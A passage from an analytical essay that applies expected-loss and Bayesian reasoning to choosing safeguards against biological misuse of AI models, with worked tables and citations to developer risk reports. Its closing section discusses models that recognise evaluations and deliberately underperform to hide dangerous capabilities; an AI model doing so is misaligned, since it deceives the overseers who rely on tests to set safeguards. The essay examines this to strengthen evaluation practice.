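- **Misuse filters.** Anyone can use the model, but filters block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry.
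- **Restricted access.** Only organisations that the developer has vetted can use the model.
- **A pause.** The developer holds the model back until it has better evidence or better protections.

The table gives the loss from each option in units, where one unit is the loss from adding filters to a harmless model.

| Option | Loss if the model has the capability | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
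| No added safeguard | 300 | 0 |
| Misuse filters | 201 | 1 |
| Restricted access | 156 | 6 |
| Pause | 106 | 56 |

The 300 units are an average that already accounts for the likelihood that nobody succeeds in misusing the model. Filters prevent 100 of them, restricted access 150, and a pause 250. Each safeguard also has its own drawbacks, which are the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

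Adding filters therefore saves 99 units if the model is capable and wastes 1 if it is harmless. A miss is 99 times as bad as a needless trigger, so the treatment formula gives a cut-off of 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 percent. Moving from filters to restricted access saves 45 units if the model is capable and wastes 5 if it is harmless, so the cut-off is 10 percent. Moving from restricted access to a pause saves or wastes 50 units, so the cut-off is 50 percent, and the developer should pause only if the model is more likely than not to have the capability.

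### The starting probability

Before testing, the developer estimates a 20 percent chance that the model has the capability. Experts could defend very different figures. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that models help much beyond what the internet already offers. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Much of the disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict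 Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes experts as significantly divided over how much it matters.

For the strongest models of late 2026, 20 percent is probably too low, because Anthropic reportedly found in its own tests that Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift. The figure better suits a smaller model released alongside a stronger one, as Claude Sonnet 4 was in 2025. In a trial described in Anthropic's February Risk Report, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those with only the internet, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high.

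Anthropic's cut-off in that trial was 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70 percent. Opus 4's users scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so the model stayed under the cut-off, but not by a safe margin. Anthropic gave it the stronger protections anyway, as a developer with a low cut-off for filters should.

### From a test result to a decision

The developer's test flags 90 percent of models that have the capability (its sensitivity) and clears 70 percent of those that don't (its specificity). Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the capability.

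| Test result | Has the capability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Negative | 20 | 560 | 580 |

After a positive result, the chance that the capability is real is 180 ÷ 420, or about 43 percent. After a negative result, it is 20 ÷ 580, or about 3.4 percent.

A second test with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first test's, will flag 162 of the 180 capable models and 72 of the 240 harmless ones that the first test flagged. Two positive results therefore raise the chance that a model is capable to 162 ÷ 234, or about 69 percent. Two negative results lower it to 2 ÷ 394, or about 0.5 percent.

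To compare the options, the developer weights each loss by its probability. After one negative result, for example, filters have an expected loss of 3.4% × 201 + 96.6% × 1, or about 7.9 units. The lowest loss in each row is in bold.

| Evidence | Chance the capability is real | No added safeguard | Filters | Restricted access | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two negatives | 0.5% | **1.5** | 2.0 | 6.8 | 56.3 |
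| One negative | 3.4% | 10.3 | **7.9** | 11.2 | 57.7 |
| No test | 20% | 60.0 | 41.0 | **36.0** | 66.0 |
| One positive | 43% | 128.6 | 86.7 | **70.3** | 77.4 |
| Two positives | 69% | 207.7 | 139.5 | 109.8 | **90.6** |

Filters are justified even after a negative test, because 3.4 percent is above the 1 percent cut-off for using them. One positive test justifies restricting access, but a pause is justified only after a second positive.

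No single test result can remove the need for filters, so the developer doesn't have to wait for one before building them. The test helps the developer decide what else to do. Without testing, the best option is restricted access, which has an expected loss of 36 units. One test lowers the average loss to 34.1 units, and always running a second lowers it to 29.4. The second test reduces the loss more than the first because only two matching results can justify a pause or remove the need for filters.

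### What would change each decision

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the best option after each result.

| Assumption | One negative | One positive | Two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Filters | Restricted access | Pause |
| Starting chance of 5% | No added safeguard | Restricted access | Restricted access |
| Starting chance of 50% | Restricted access | Pause | Pause |
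| Harm ten times smaller | No added safeguard | Filters | Filters |
| Harm ten times larger | Restricted access | Pause | Pause |
| Filters prevent 80% of the harm | Filters | Restricted access | Restricted access |
| 80% of false positives recur on the second test | Filters | Restricted access | Restricted access |
| Tests catch only 50% of capable models | Restricted access | Restricted access | Restricted access |

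The decision not to pause after one positive test is fragile. It reverses if the starting chance is above 25 percent instead of 20, a difference no expert could reliably judge. It also reverses if a miss is more than 1.33 times as bad as a needless pause, instead of equally bad. The decision to keep filters after a negative test is much more robust. It holds unless the starting chance is below 6.6 percent or a miss is less than 28 times as bad as a needless filter.

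Two positive tests justify a pause only if their errors are fairly independent. If both tests mainly measure written knowledge, a model that can reproduce textbook material but can't help in a laboratory will probably test positive on both. When more than about two thirds of the first test's false positives recur on the second, the chance that a model with two positives has the capability is below 50 percent. A laboratory trial would be a better second test than another set of questions.

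The same applies to negative results. If the second test misses more than about one in five of the capable models that the first test missed, two negative results no longer bring the chance that a model is capable below 1 percent, and the filters should stay.

In the row where filters prevent 80 percent of the harm, the other safeguards remove the same share of the remainder as before, which leaves too little harm to justify a pause. The filters' own cut-off falls to about 0.4 percent, so even two independent negative results wouldn't justify removing them. Anthropic has published one rough guide to how well its filters work. It expected effective, publicly known ways around all of them to exist on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. It reported in February that it knew of none from at least the previous six months, though it had been slower than it hoped to fix those it found privately.

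### Converting units into deaths and dollars

The size of the harm matters as much as the starting chance. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the harm from individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people with the skills by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths.

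In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. This increase means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave somewhat lower estimates, and their medians imply about 6,000 more deaths.

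*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers a wider danger, any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median forecast among its 46 experts was a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models gained certain abilities. The two studies agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute ran this one and helped with Righetti's survey.

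If the example's 300 units stand for $100 billion a year, one unit is about $330 million. The assumed cost to society is then $330 million a year for needless filters, and about $17 billion more for a needless pause than for restricted access. Someone who thinks $17 billion is too high should want a lower cut-off for pausing. The conversion is rough because Righetti's figure is for a world in which AI in general has these abilities, and one more model among several would add less.

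Righetti's central estimate for yearly deaths in the AI scenario is 14,000, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000. That range includes a tenfold error in either direction. An error that large changes the decision in every column of the table above except one, where a pause is already the strictest option.

### A statement the developer could publish

Anthropic's February Risk Report gives its overall risk-benefit determination in two sentences, with no figures. A developer could publish a much more useful analysis on one page. The illustrative version below is written as if after one positive test. It begins with the options, and its ranges cover starting probabilities from 5 to 50 percent.

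| Option | Expected harm from misuse | Cost of the safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 129 (41–225) | 0 | 129 (41–225) |
| Filters | 86 (27–150) | 1 | 87 (28–151) |
| Restricted access | 64 (20–113) | 6 | 70 (26–119) |
| Pause | 21 (7–38) | 56 | 77 (63–94) |

The rest of the page explains the choice:

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to vetted organisations only, with filters |
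| Chance the capability is real | 43 percent (14–75) |
| Expected benefit | 59 fewer units of loss than with no added safeguard |
| Certainty | Low. Nobody has measured the test's error rates on models known to have the capability, and the harm could be ten times larger or smaller |
| Value judgements | A miss is 99 times as bad as needless filters, nine times as bad as needless restriction, and as bad as a needless pause. Harm to strangers counts in full |
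| Closest alternative | A pause, which would be better if the starting chance were above 25 percent |
| Dissent | Two of nine reviewers would pause now, because they put the starting chance at 30 percent. Their reasons are attached |
| Review date | In three months, or before the release of a more capable model if that is sooner |
| Stricter if | A second, independent test is positive, or someone gets dangerous help past the filters |
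| Looser if | A second, independent test is negative, which would lower the chance to 9.7 percent |

The ranges for restricted access and a pause overlap a great deal. In the last row, 9.7 percent is only just below the 10 percent cut-off for restricted access, so the developer might reasonably ask for a third test before opening the model to everyone.

The dissent entry should identify the number people disagree about. Anthropic's August report included a critical review by one of its own models, which disclosed that the decision to raise one risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web. That was unusually open, but a reader who also knew which assumption divided the staff could look for evidence on it.

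Developers already collect some of the data that the revision conditions would require. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A developer could state in advance how many such cases, and how serious, would lead it to reopen the decision.

This analysis assumes that restricting access does 5 units of harm, a figure that would need a better estimate. Anthropic reported in February that over 10,000 scientists had used its connectors for scientific literature in the previous 28 days. It had set aside up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters for one large life sciences company, and a few hundred people elsewhere also had them. Vetting every scientist with a good use for the model would take a lot of work, and the harm from restriction depends mostly on how many are still waiting for access.

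### How the analysis can go wrong

#### Numbers chosen to fit a decision

A developer can, without lying, set the starting chance at 20 percent if it wants to avoid a pause or at 30 percent if it wants to look cautious. To make this harder, the developer could let outsiders set the starting chance, and could publish both that figure and the cost ratios before it runs the test.

The developer could also change the definition of the capability. Anterola and colleagues quote a system card from April 2026 in which Anthropic conceded that, "at face value", the wording of its higher weapons threshold already applied to "many models". Anthropic thought this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to do the same when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless.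 He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen rules, but wants a much stricter standard for changing a threshold that a model is about to cross. In the worked example, a new definition would require a new starting chance and a new test, and the developer should publish the result under both definitions.

#### False precision

The 43 percent figure comes from three invented numbers, though it looks like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological misuse from the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm each would do. They concluded that nobody can yet defend such a threshold, partly because sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check the estimates against real cases. Better surveys of experts can make these estimates more precise, but they can't show whether the estimates are right.

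Breaking a risk into steps can make the uncertainty more visible, but only if the developer keeps the whole range. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the danger from novel weapons in its August report by combining three probabilities: a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group tries, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade. Multiplying those ranges gives a 400-fold spread, which matches the gap between the report's highest estimate, 1 in 50 per decade, and its lowest, 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest estimate is too low.

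The calculation is still useful despite that spread. In the worked example, it shows that filters remain justified under most changes in the assumptions and that the case for a pause depends on close judgements. The developer should publish those findings along with the central estimate.

#### Omitted harms

An analysis can be right about every route to harm it covers and still leave out an important one. Anthropic's February report did not consider the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, which had an eleven-month filter gap. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic searched them, it flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there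 were similar problems it didn't know about, which is a reason to assume that filters prevent less harm than their tests suggest.

The downsides of safeguards are just as easy to leave out. In February Anthropic warned that extending its filters to every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk from such weapons very low would do society more good than harm. It did not estimate how much research could be lost, and an analysis that omits this loss in effect treats it as zero.

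#### Models that behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a test might underperform on it, whereas a tumour can't lower its own PSA reading. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as a control group, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, both below the cut-off of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so this could be chance, but the model may also have realised it was in a trial. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

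In the last row of the sensitivity table, capable models hide the ability often enough that the test catches only roughly 50 percent of them instead of 90. A negative result then leaves a 15 percent chance that the model has the capability. Two negatives still leave an 11 percent chance, even if the tests are independent, and they won't be if the model recognises both as tests. Restricted access is the best option after any of these results, so the developer learns nothing useful from testing. It would do better to spend the money finding out whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use.
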